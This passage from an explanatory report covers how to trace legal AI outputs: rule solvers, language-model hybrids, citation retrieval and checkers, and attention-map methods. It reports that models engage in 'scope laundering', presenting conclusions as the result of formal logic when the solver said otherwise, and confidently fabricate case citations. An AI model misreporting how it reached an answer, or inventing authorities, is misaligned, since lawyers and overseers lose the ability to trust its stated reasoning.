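The language models received the full text of the law and the facts as labelled values, so they had nothing to look up. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 answered all 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly, Sonnet 4.6 answered 62 and Opus 4.6 answered 61. Simpson and colleagues reran each of Opus's seven failed scenarios ten more times and got no correct answers, so taking a majority vote over several runs would not have helped. With a prompt that told it to evaluate each exemption independently, Opus rejected four eligible people instead of seven, but it now accepted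 20 who were ineligible, and its score dropped to 44.

When they repeated the test in April with the same prompt and model names, Opus scored 67 and Sonnet 60. On a separate set of construction insurance scenarios, GPT-5.4 went from 56 out of 58 to a perfect score on an enlarged set of 74. They also withdrew an earlier claim that GPT-5.4 did worse with less reasoning effort, because they could not reproduce it. So the experiment no longer supports the claim that leading models fail at nested exceptions of this depth. It does show that a model's behaviour, unlike a stored set of rules, can change between an audit and the day someone relies on it, even if the model's name stays the same.

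The solver's score of 100% on these tests means little because the researchers measured it against the rules they had written for it. Their comparison on LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks, is better evidence, although they have a commercial interest in the result. In that comparison, a language model, Sonnet 4.6, first extracted the facts from ordinary text, and the combined system answered 900 of 949 cases correctly. It got 45 of 47 right on the definition of hearsay, which has several conditions, while Sonnet alone got 35. But on six tasks that the researchers drew at random, the system's overall advantage over Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant. Most of those tasks involve a single question about a single clause, so the solver has nothing to combine. The system's answer is then, in the researchers' words, "the LLM extractor's binary judgement, run through a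 one-clause rule".

#### Translating legal text into logic

Most of the risk in a hybrid therefore lies in the translation. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tests this translation on real non-disclosure agreements. Each test item pairs a contract passage *P* with a statement *H*. *P* *entails* *H* if *P* and "not *H*" cannot both be true, and *contradicts* *H* if *P* and *H* cannot both be true. Otherwise, the right answer is "neutral".

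Five language models classified the items in three ways: reading the text directly, translating it into logic and stating what a solver would conclude, or translating it into logic and having the Z3 solver produce the answer. Always guessing the most common label would score 48%.

| Model | Reads the text | Reports a result from its own logic | Z3 runs the same logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
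| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Every model scored higher when it reported the result itself than when Z3 computed it. Some of the gap comes from code that still didn't run properly after three repair attempts, which happened with 28.7% of Llama's items and 23.6% of DeepSeek's. Claude had no such failures but still showed a gap.

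The higher-scoring versions are harder to trace. The models often output "entailment" or "contradiction" as the result of formal reasoning when Z3 returned "neutral" for the same formulas. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*, and its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% without Qwen's invalid code). A builder who picked the most accurate version of Claude would get a system that displays logical formulas but reaches its answer some other way. The remedy, at least in principle, is simply to run the solver, keep its output and take the conclusion only from that output.

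The formulas can also be wrong. One contract passage said only that a party must return materials on request within a certain number of days, with the number left blank. The translation added permissions and clauses that outlast the contract. In the prison case, a translator might add the statement "reading prisoners' mail prevents crime", and the state would then satisfy the legitimate aim element regardless of the evidence.

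Leaving out assumptions causes the opposite problem. One agreement covered all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed", and annotators had to decide whether confidential information could include things said aloud. Most lawyers would say yes. Under strict logic the answer is neutral, because the formula doesn't include the assumption that speech is a form of disclosure. When Wang and colleagues re-annotated 400 examples by this standard, 71 labels changed from entailment to neutral. Their two annotators agreed on 81% of the items, and most disagreements were about whether an inference needed an extra assumption. A hybrid system has to record such assumptions explicitly, which helps with tracing as long as the log marks them as assumptions and doesn't attribute them to a clause that doesn't contain them.

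Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. A program that runs may still encode a different rule from the legal text, as *Law And Order* (2026) points out for tax law. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) check translations of Texas statutes by translating a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then comparing the two formulas. Suppose the prison rule exempts letters to lawyers and the first translation drops the exemption. The English made from it will lack the exemption too, so the second formula will match the first and the check will pass. The method also handles each rule separately, although statutes often rely on definitions and conditions elsewhere. Simpson and colleagues rely mainly on test cases written by legal experts, which can catch a missing exemption if an expert thought to write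 a case for it.

### Retrieval with citations

Most lawyers who use AI for research will meet a third design. The system searches a database of statutes and judgments, gives the best matches to a language model and prompts it to answer with citations. The builder can log the search, the passages it returned, their versions and the time. This log shows what the model received, but a separate test is needed to find out whether a cited passage influenced the answer. The passage may also not fully support the sentence that cites it.

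Legal AI systems use retrieval because language models cite badly from memory. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) turned 1,000 United States judgments into research questions and asked 21 models, without any search, for the authorities the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. The test is strict, since a relevant case counts as wrong if the court did not cite it. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers named specific cases instead of admitting uncertainty. Instructions to abstain when unsure reduced these confident fabrications but did not produce more correct citations. The models were better at checking citations than at supplying them, with scores between roughly 40 and 96.

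Newer models have not steadily improved on this. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of citations that pointed to no real case, or to a case with a different name, fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Later models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. These figures exclude real cases cited for points they do not support.

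Retrieval doesn't remove the errors. According to Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues found false citations in 17–33% of responses from leading legal AI tools. That range is a percentage of responses, and one response can contain many citations, so it can't be compared with the 6.57% for GPT-5.1 to see whether retrieval helps.

#### How well automatic checkers work

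A second AI system can check the first one's citations. To measure how well this works, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short texts, most of them excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, and planted errors in half of those excerpts. They report *recall*, the share of planted errors that a checker found, and *precision*, the share of its warnings that were correct.

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
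|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 with search tools | 40.8% | 84.4% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% |

With search tools, GPT-5 found most of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. Which is better depends on who reads the warnings. A law clerk with time to check them might prefer GPT-5, while a busy lawyer may stop reading a list that is mostly wrong. In real filings, where a smaller share of citations are false, a larger share of both systems' warnings would probably be false alarms.

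Detection rates also varied by type of error. Almost all the checkers that used search found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 found only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. It found 83.2% of misstated holdings, but this is limited evidence that it can reliably check whether an authority supports a claim. Of the 1,300 texts, 300 were statements of holdings written by language models, and 258 of those were false, so a checker that marked them all false would also have scored well on them.

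#### Why the database determines the error rate

A checker that looks up citations can only report that its database doesn't contain one. Some real authorities will always be missing. Let *e* be the share of citations that are invented and *c* the share of the real ones that the database contains. If the checker flags everything it cannot find, the error rate it reports is

$$e + (1 - e)(1 - c)$$

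Take a model that invents 1% of its citations, with a database that covers 85% of the real ones. The reported rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.15, or about 16%. Now take a model that invents 5% but sticks to famous cases, of which the database has 95%. Its reported rate is just under 10%, so the worse model looks better. (The figures are invented.)

Ovcharov observed something very similar. He asked four commercial language models 100 questions on Ukrainian law and checked the statute articles they cited against a database of articles cited in Ukrainian court decisions. The first version of the database drew on about 33,000 decisions, and 15–21% of the models' citations looked invented when checked against it. Ten weeks later, a new version covered 58 million decisions. The apparent error rate for the same answers fell to 0.1–1.1%, and the ranking of the four models changed. All 54 citations flagged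 using the smaller database were real articles, according to an independent register of legislation.

The large database flagged four citations. Two gave article numbers higher than the last article in the relevant code. One was a real article that no court in the database had cited, and Ovcharov could not classify the last, which may be a repealed provision. With so few errors left, the differences between the models were too small to be statistically meaningful. The models may still differ in how often they cite a real article for a proposition it doesn't support, which a lookup cannot detect.

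He left a fifth system, his own retrieval tool, out of the comparison because it searched the same collection of judgments that the database came from. Almost anything it retrieved would be in the database, so the overlap would inflate its score. The same problem arises when a vendor checks its tool's citations against the tool's own library.

Better citation checkers make some allowance for gaps in a database. Liu and colleagues' test set included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of American judgments, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0% because it often searched elsewhere too. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a judgment is still good law.

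The trace should therefore record "not found in this database" separately from "does not exist", and keep the database's name, date and known gaps with the result. Routine maintenance overwrote Ovcharov's small database, so nobody can rerun his original check.

### Classifiers and free-standing language models

The last design has no rules and no search. The builder of an Article 8 classifier can store the input, the score, the model version and even every intermediate value, but none of these links the score to an element or an authority. A language model without search may write elements and citations, but the system keeps no record tying them to its conclusion. In both cases, the builder has to recover the causal part of the trace through tests, such as rerunning the model without F4.

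In *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary*, Porębski (2024) distinguishes models that a person can read directly, opaque models that come with a separate explanation method, and opaque models with no adequate explanation. He would bar models with no adequate explanation from all judicial use, because the parties and the higher courts need reasons they can assess. For criminal law, he would allow only models that people can read directly.

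He starts from the power criminal courts have over a person and the imbalance between the state and the accused. Explanations added to an opaque model are approximate and can be unstable, so they leave some doubt about why it gave a particular result. Criminal procedure resolves doubts in favour of the accused, so a conviction that relied on such a model could be challenged because of that doubt alone, and in an extreme case a flaw in the software might lead to an acquittal. Civil cases are usually about money, and civil courts put more value on speed, so he sees room there for opaque models with good explanations.

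One reply is that rules take a lot of work to write and maintain. Simpson and colleagues call rule-writing the bottleneck of their own system. Even when a language model drafts the rules, experts have to write the test cases and someone has to revise the rules when the law changes. Amrollahi and colleagues needed close to 200 basic terms for their Texas statutes, and they consider checking the formulas by hand impractical at scale.

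A rule system can also answer only the questions its builders foresaw. The immigration tests in *Confidently Wrong* cover just two isolated requirements for citizenship, and a system for a whole area of law would need to cover many more. A model that is transparent in principle can also become too large to read. Porębski, for example, would not count a decision tree with 10,000 nodes as interpretable.

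The strongest reply concerns *open-textured* terms, words such as "necessary" or "reasonable" whose limits nobody can settle in advance. In *Szuluk*, English and Strasbourg judges applied the same test to the same facts and disagreed about proportionality. A readable model of Article 8 would need an input for necessity or for the factors behind it, and a person or another system would have to supply the value. If a language model supplies it, the step that decides the case is not readable, even though the rest of the system is.

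Wang and colleagues suggest a way to use readable models despite this. When the solver cannot reach a conclusion, it could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would produce one and show them to a lawyer. In the prison case, it might report that a violation follows if the lawyer accepts "reading every letter without suspicion was not necessary". The lawyer would accept or reject the statement, and the trace would record her name and reasons. They propose this as future work and have not tested it.

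Porębski's demand for a readable model is therefore reasonable for the parts of criminal law that reduce to rules, such as time limits, age thresholds and sentence calculations. A rule program can handle these, and an opaque model would only add doubt. For open-textured terms, requiring a readable model mostly ensures that people can see where the judgment is made. The judgment can still be wrong, and a person still has to make it or answer for it.

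A builder can also combine designs, for instance by using retrieval to find the authorities, a solver for the first three elements of Article 8 and a lawyer for necessity. The table compares each design on its own. Its last row covers whether the system really used the fact or authority, an entry that every link needs.

| Link | Rule or argument model | Hybrid with solver | Retrieval with citations | Classifier or free-standing language model |
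|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to element | Kept | Kept, if the translation is right | Only as the answer states it | Classifier: none. Language model: only as the answer states it |
| Element to fact | Kept from the entered factor onwards | Kept from the extracted value onwards | Only as the answer states it | Classifier: none. Language model: only as the answer states it |
| Fact to record | Only if the person entering factors notes the page | Only if the extraction step stores the passage | Only if the system also searches the case file | Not kept |
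| Claim to authority | Kept, if each rule carries its source | Kept, but less reliable where a similarity search chose the clause | Citation kept, support unchecked | Classifier: none. Language model: cited from memory |
| Authority to version and jurisdiction | Kept, if the rules carry dates and a legal system | Kept, if the stored rules carry both | Kept, if the database stores both | Not kept |
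| Principle to considerations | Argument model: kept. Plain rules: a yes-or-no input | Usually a yes-or-no input | Only as the answer states it | Classifier: none. Language model: only as the answer states it |
| Evidence that the system used it | Yes, from the inputs onwards | Yes for the solver, unknown for the language model | Shows what the model received, not what it used | Unknown until someone tests it |

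## Reading attention weights over the facts of a case

A classifier keeps no record of which facts produced its score, but many classifiers compute *attention weights*, which look like such a record. These weights are the proportions in which a model combines the parts of a text when it builds a representation of the whole. Developers can print them next to the facts of a case as a map, with darker shading for larger weights. The map takes almost no extra work to produce because the model has to compute the weights anyway, and lawyers find it easy to read.

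### How attention works

Suppose the Article 8 classifier treats each of the four facts in the prison case as one unit. It first turns every fact into a *vector*, a list of numbers. Attention then combines the four vectors into one:

1. The model computes a *query*, a vector that represents what the combined result is for, such as deciding on Article 8.
2. It computes a *key* for each fact by multiplying the fact's vector by a matrix of numbers learned in training.
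3. It compares the query with each key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. Dividing by the square root of the key's length keeps the results in a manageable range. The outcome is the fact's *score*.
4. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
5. The model takes the weighted average of the facts' vectors, or of a third learned version of them called *values*.

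For a fact *j* with score *s*<sub>*j*</sub>, softmax gives the weight

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The table shows this calculation for invented scores of 0, 1, 2 and 1. Each fact's value is a single invented number rather than the hundreds a real model would use, which keeps the last step short.

| Fact | Score | *e* to the score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
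| F1: remand prison | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 |
| F2: letters to his doctor | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| F3: staff read them | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.53 |
| F4: rule allowed reading every letter | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.59 |

The map highlights F3, which has more than half the weight. F4 decides the case in law, yet it gets the same weight as F2 and less than the 0.25 it would get if the model weighted all four facts equally. This could easily happen if the query came from the text of Article 8, which contains the words "correspondence" and "interference", a close match for a fact about opened letters, but no words about suspicion.

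The last column shows that a weight isn't the same as a contribution. F4 adds slightly more to the average than F3 does, because its value is larger.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all four scores would leave the weights unchanged. Because the weights must add up to 1, some fact usually gets the largest weight even if none is relevant. A weight also means little without the number of units that share the total. In a file of 70 sentences, an equal share is about 0.014, so a weight of 0.05 would stand out.

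### A model that offers its top sentences as the explanation

Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) built a classifier around this mechanism in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*. The classifier, Attention-over-Sentences, predicts which statutes are relevant to a case. An existing language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence of the case and the text of each statute into a vector of 768 numbers. The statute's vector supplies the query, and the sentence vectors supply the keys. Each statute has its own learned matrices, so the same case produces one set of weights for Article 8 and another for Article 14.

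Each statute also has three *heads*, which are separate sets of weights computed side by side. The model joins the three weighted averages and passes them through two further layers, which classify the statute as relevant or not. The explanation consists of the sentence with the largest weight in each head. This gives three sentences, or fewer if the same sentence has the largest weight in more than one head.

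Some of the results look very good. In one case under Article 14, which prohibits discrimination, the model picked the applicant's allegation that officers had repeatedly referred to his Roma origin. In another case, under Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment, it picked a forensic finding of bruises.

The design helps with tracing because Sentence-BERT processes each sentence separately, so a weight on sentence 28 applies only to that sentence's words. In many other models, the vector for one sentence also contains information from its neighbours.

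On its European data, the model predicts which articles applicants *alleged* a state had violated, whether or not the court agreed. For the prison case, the right output would be "Article 8 is relevant", and F3 would be a good reason for it. F4 matters for whether the state loses, which this model doesn't predict. The model also doesn't divide the article into elements. One set of sentences has to cover interference, legal basis, aim and necessity, and nothing ties a particular attention head to a particular element.

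The weights don't by themselves show that the model compared the facts with the law, even though the statute's text supplies the query. Pawar and colleagues tested how much that text contributes by replacing the statute vectors with random ones. On the European cases, the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall, here averaged over the articles) fell from 0.763 to 0.692. On the Indian cases, it fell from 0.355 to 0.322. The wording of the statutes helps, but most of the performance remains without it, presumably because each statute's own matrices learn from past cases what to pick out. The model also needs retraining to handle a new or amended statute, which limits what it can contribute to linking an authority to its version.

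#### What happened when the sentences were deleted

To check the explanations, Pawar and colleagues ran the model twice more for every statute it had predicted. In one run, they deleted the explanation sentences from the case. The share of predictions that disappeared is the *necessity factor*, which is unrelated to the necessity element of Article 8. In the other run, they kept only the explanation sentences. The share of predictions that remained is the *sufficiency factor*.

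| Cases | Predictions | Disappeared without the sentences | Survived on the sentences alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian courts, 100 sections of the Penal Code | 59,087 | 25,429 (0.430) | 41,900 (0.709) |
| European Court of Human Rights, 10 articles | 1,657 | 202 (0.122) | 1,495 (0.902) |

On the European cases, the selected sentences were nearly always enough to produce the prediction, but they were rarely necessary. Pawar and colleagues think the figure of 0.122 is low probably because these case descriptions are longer and repeat themselves. In the prison case, for example, a model could easily predict Article 8 without F3, because F4 still mentions staff reading letters and F2 still mentions letters to a doctor.

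Repetition is a plausible reason, but Pawar and colleagues didn't test it, and the European test cases are only about a quarter longer than the Indian ones (72 sentences on average against 57). They also don't report how often the model makes the same prediction from three randomly chosen sentences, a comparison needed to interpret the high sufficiency figure. The model may predict a common article from very little text, since there were only ten articles to choose from and training counted relevant statutes three times as heavily as irrelevant ones.

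The 0.122 figure means that deleting every sentence in the explanation would have left 1,455 of the 1,657 European predictions unchanged. This matters to anyone who follows the suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and tells people how far different data would have changed the result. It would usually be true to say that the sentences were enough for this model to reach its prediction, but too strong to say that it predicted Article 8 because of them.

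Both factors measure only whether a prediction flips. Unlike the formal sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, they don't reflect a large drop in confidence that leaves the prediction unchanged. They also include wrong predictions, which made up more than half of the predictions on the Indian cases, so a sentence can be both necessary and sufficient for predicting a statute that doesn't apply.

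#### Answers hidden in the facts

Pawar and colleagues also found that some case descriptions in the two datasets, both widely used, contained labels the model had to predict, a fault called *label leakage*. One Indian description reported that the police had registered an offence under "Sections 498A, 506B, 324 of IPC", and two of those sections were among the labels. A model trained on such text can score well by copying section numbers, but a lawyer with a new case would have no such numbers to give it.

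They noticed the problem while reading cases at random, and replaced all numbers in the descriptions with a fixed character. Masking only the section numbers would have kept more information, but courts write them in so many ways that some would have been missed. Replacing every number also removes dates and sums of money. In a case like *Jankauskas*, the model's input would no longer include the number of letters the prison had opened, which was 362.

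Some leaks also remain after the numbers are masked. One of their examples quotes a court on "the prohibition of discrimination pursuant to Article 14". With the number masked, the sentence still contains the title of Article 14.

### Older maps of legal cases

Shading the facts of a case by attention goes back at least to Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*. They collected about 11,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and trained several models on them, including a hierarchical attention network. This network first weights the words within each fact to build a vector for that fact, then weights the facts to build a vector for the case. Its weights can be used to shade both individual words and whole facts.

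The published attention map covers a case in which the court found a violation of Article 3. The model gave high weights to facts 2 to 4, which describe police officers beating the applicant for hours and the medical examination that followed. Within the facts, it highlighted words such as "concussion" and "bruises". But it also gave high weights to the first fact, which seems irrelevant, and to names such as "Kharkiv" and its "District Police Station".

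The place names could have meant that the model was basing its predictions on where the events happened. To check, Chalkidis and colleagues replaced all the names they could detect with general tags such as "LOCATION", then retrained and retested the models. The hierarchical network's F1 score fell only slightly, from 80.5 to 80.2. A BERT-based model's score fell further, from 82.0 to 80.1, and they took this as a sign of bias.

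The attention map prompted a useful test, which showed that a network trained without names does about as well. The original network may still have relied on "Kharkiv", and finding out would require changing the name in that network's input. Chalkidis and colleagues called attention scores "far from being justifications that legal practitioners could trust".

Another of their models had a separate set of attention weights for each article, as Attention-over-Sentences does now. Such *label-wise* attention doesn't always yield a map of the facts. The outcome model in *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (2026) first compresses the whole case into a single vector, because that worked better than weighting individual tokens. It then compares this vector with one learned vector per outcome and applies softmax across the outcomes. The resulting weights add up to 1 across the possible outcomes,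 so they don't show which fact mattered. Checking what the weights are divided among can prevent this misreading of an attention map.

#### Comparing maps with lawyers' markings

One way to check an attention map meant for lawyers is to compare it with the passages lawyers would mark. Paul, Goyal and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain*, using 56 judgments of the Supreme Court of India. The models were given each judgment without its final decision and had to predict whether the court accepted at least one of the appeals in the case. Five legal experts had separately marked the passages that were crucial to the outcome.

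The models processed each judgment in chunks of 128 tokens and gave each chunk an attention weight. For each expert, Paul and colleagues computed the share of all the marked tokens that fell in each chunk. That gave two sets of shares over the same chunks, which they compared using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If *q* is the expert's share and *p* the model's, one form of it is

$$\sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

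It is zero if the two sets are identical and grows the more they differ. The table gives each model's average over the five experts, next to its F1 score on the full test set.

| Model | Further training on Indian law | F1 | Divergence from the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBERT | No | 78.2 | 44.9 |
| InLegalBERT | Yes | 83.1 | 43.6 |
| CaseLawBERT | No | 82.4 | 50.9 |
| InCaseLawBERT | Yes | 82.8 | 41.6 |
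| CustomInLawBERT | Trained only on Indian law | 79.6 | 44.5 |

Further training on Indian law brought both LegalBERT and CaseLawBERT closer to the experts, CaseLawBERT by much more. These are the cleanest comparisons in the table because the models in each pair split text into tokens the same way and so have the same chunks. More accurate models didn't always agree more with the experts. InLegalBERT predicted best but wasn't the closest to the experts, and CaseLawBERT was the furthest from them even though it was four points more accurate than LegalBERT.

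These figures are hard to judge because Paul and colleagues don't explain the scale, and they report neither how far the experts differed from one another nor how a map with equal weights would have scored. The equal-weights score matters because a map can do worse than that. Suppose an expert marks only F4 in the prison case. The invented map, which gives F4 a weight of 0.20, has a divergence of 1.63. A map that gives all four facts 0.25, and so doesn't distinguish between them, is closer to the expert, with a divergence of 1.39.

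Even perfect agreement between the experts and the models would show only that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful. The input also included the court's own reasoning, which isn't available to someone predicting a case before judgment, so the experts and the models could both pick out passages in which the judges had already said what mattered.

### Large language models

Each of the legal classifiers above has a top attention layer that produces one or a few maps. A large language model has several attention heads in each layer, and each head produces its own map for every token the model writes. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which deals with models that reason about images, describes one with 32 layers of 36 heads, which gives 1,152 attention values for each pair of an output passage and an input region. In such a model, F4 would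 have 1,152 weights for a single passage of output, and someone would have to decide how to combine them.

#### Averaging and choosing heads

The simplest way is to average the weights from all the attention heads. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) compared this average with the effect of removing parts of the input. The average worked reasonably well for some models and badly for others. In one example, the small model Phi-3.5-mini had to find a player's shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. One head put high weights on the three distances mentioned in the answer, while others put theirs on seemingly unrelated words. The average across all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

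The *attention sink* also distorts averages. As Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, language models tend to put a large share of their attention on the first token of the text. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) links this to the way these models process text, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier ones. Every later token can draw on the first, but the first can draw on no other. In training it becomes a place to put surplus attention, whatever the word means. If a prompt opens with "The applicant", an averaged map may shade "The" more darkly than anything in F4. Whoever draws the map should leave the first token out and recompute the shares. (The hierarchical network of 2019 overweighted its first *fact*, but it processed text in both directions, so its reason must have been a different one.)

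Another option is to choose the heads that matter. Choosing by eye is risky, because with more than a thousand maps, one of them is likely to highlight F4 by chance. A lawyer who picked that one would be selecting for plausibility. Cohen-Wang and colleagues choose by experiment instead. Their method, AT2, gives each head *h* in layer *l* a coefficient *θ*, and scores a passage *i* as

$$\tau_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(i)$$

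where *a* is the attention that the head pays to the passage, averaged over the words of the answer. To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples, removed random parts of each input 32 times and recorded how the probability of the model's original answer changed. Heads whose weights predicted those changes got large coefficients.

In an invented example, one head gives F3 a weight of 0.6 and F4 a weight of 0.1, and a second head does the reverse. Averaging the two heads gives each fact a score of 0.35. If the experiments show that the second head is far more informative, so that the first head gets a coefficient of 0.1 and the second 0.9, F3 scores 0.15 and F4 scores 0.55.

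On question answering and news summaries, AT2 predicted the effect of removing text about as well as methods that run many removals for each new case, with a fraction of the computation. Its coefficients also carried over from general training examples to specific tasks. These results are probably the best evidence that attention contains usable information about what a language model relies on, but they come from models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the test sets consisted of court cases. Because AT2 is trained to predict the effects of removals, a lawyer with a single important case can instead measure the effect directly by deleting F4 and running the model again.

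All of these methods need the attention weights, which can be hard to get. Common software for running language models, such as FlashAttention, never stores the full table of weights, so the builder has to recompute the relevant parts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this took less than half as long as running the model once. A firm that uses a commercial model over the internet normally can't get the attention weights at all.

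#### Attention rollout

Averaging also ignores the order of the layers. By the second layer, the vector at F3's position already contains information from other facts, so attention to that position is partly attention to them. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed *attention rollout* to follow the information back to the input. In each layer, rollout averages the heads into one table of weights *A*. It then mixes this half and half with the identity matrix *I*, because each layer adds its result to the vector that was already there. Finally, it multiplies the tables of all *L* layers:

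$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(I + A_L)\cdots\tfrac{1}{2}(I + A_2)\,\tfrac{1}{2}(I + A_1)$$

Suppose the earlier weights of 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 and 0.20 come from the second layer of a two-layer model, and that in the first layer F3's position attended only to F4 while every other position attended only to itself. Rollout then treats the first layer's output at F3's position as half F3 and half F4, so it splits the 0.53 equally between them. The shares among the facts become 0.07, 0.20, 0.27 and 0.46, and the map now highlights F4.

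Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. The final layer's raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with those effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout. They also tested DistilBERT, a larger model trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, but there they measured each word's importance using gradients (how much the output responds to tiny changes in the input). The correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

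They also warned that rollout would favour the first words of the input in models that write text from left to right, unless someone corrects for it. *AtMan* (2023) reports results for rollout on such a model. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, rollout reached an average precision of 23.1 in finding the relevant text, against 73.7 for a method that suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. Rollout also ignores the probabilities the model gives to different outputs, so for a classifier it produces the same map for "violation" as for "no violation". This is a serious limitation in law because the same fact can support both sides. F4, for example, supports the state on legal basis and the applicant on necessity.

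In deep models, the maps can also become alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, study this mathematically. Each row of *R* is the map for one position in the text. They measure the largest difference between any two rows with

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

which is 0 when all the rows are the same. They show that if *κ* is small, every row is close to one common map. With four positions and a *κ* of 0.05, for example, the differences between any row and the average row add up to at most 0.075. In models they trained to estimate people's age from blood measurements and similar data, *κ* fell as rollout included more layers. If the same happened in a legal model, the map for the word "correspondence" would look much like the map for "necessary", and neither would help to link facts to elements.

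Biccari and colleagues present rollout as a way to study how attention spreads through a model, and say explicitly that it is not a causal explanation. Rollout leaves out the values and the layers between one round of attention and the next, which also change the vectors. In the four-fact example, the values alone made F4 contribute more than F3.

### Uses that don't require an explanation

Researchers still dispute whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Either way, a map of the weights can suggest which facts of a case to examine, as long as someone then checks by other means whether those facts affected the prediction.

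Finding leaked labels is one such use. A builder can check which words have the highest average weights across a few thousand training cases. If section numbers or phrases such as "the prohibition of discrimination" are near the top, the case descriptions probably contain answers. Pawar and colleagues found their leaks without this step, but reading cases at random can easily miss a rare leak. A list without such words doesn't prove that the data are free of leaks, since a model can use a word that has a low weight.

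The same list may reveal shortcuts. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) documents several possible shortcuts in Strasbourg data, including traces of how researchers assembled the dataset and information related to whether a complaint was admissible. Both can appear as words, so a map may highlight them. The paper also charts the length of the texts and the state each complaint was against. A map may highlight a country's name, but it can't highlight length because length isn't a passage of text.

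Attention weights can also help builders choose passages for deletion tests. A case file with 70 sentences has 2,415 pairs of sentences, and few builders will test them all. They could start with the sentences with the largest weights, but should add any that a lawyer considers decisive and a few picked at random for comparison. In the prison case, they could test F3, which the map highlights, F4, which the lawyer considers decisive but the map does not highlight, and F1 as the comparison.

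The trace can include attention weights if the builder labels them with the model version, the layer and heads they came from, and how they were combined. The weights don't belong in the entry for evidence that the system used a fact. That entry stays "unknown" until someone has tested whether the system used the fact.

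## Why attention weights can mislead as explanations

The invented attention map shades F3 most darkly, but it doesn't show that F3 did most to produce the prediction, or that different weights would have changed it. A lawyer who sees the map will probably assume both and conclude that the classifier predicted a violation because staff read the letters.

Researchers began to test these assumptions systematically in 2019. Most of the early tests used LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. Transformers, the design behind current language models, have largely replaced LSTMs, so the error rates from those tests are mostly of historical interest. But several causes of the errors follow from the arithmetic of attention and apply to any model that uses it.

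### Different weights can give the same prediction

Suppose each fact in the prison case has a single invented value, and the model's output is the weighted average of the four values. A higher output means a more confident prediction of a violation. (The values differ from those in the earlier calculation, but the original weights are the same.)

| Fact | Value | Original weight | Alternative weight |
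|---|---|---|---|
| F1: remand prison | 0 | 0.07 | 0.4375 |
| F2: letters to his doctor | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| F3: staff read them | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| F4: rule allowed reading every letter | 2 | 0.20 | 0.5625 |
| **Output** | | about 1.125 | 1.125 |

The alternative weights give F3 a weight of 0, yet the output is the same. A map of them would suggest that the prediction came from the remand prison and the prison rule. Many other sets of weights would also work, because the four weights only have to add up to 1 and produce an average of 1.125. For a case file with 70 sentences, many more sets would work.

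Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found the same thing in trained models. They used BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions, for tasks such as judging film reviews and detecting diabetes in hospital records. In one experiment, they shuffled a model's attention weights among the words of a text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when one word had a very large weight.

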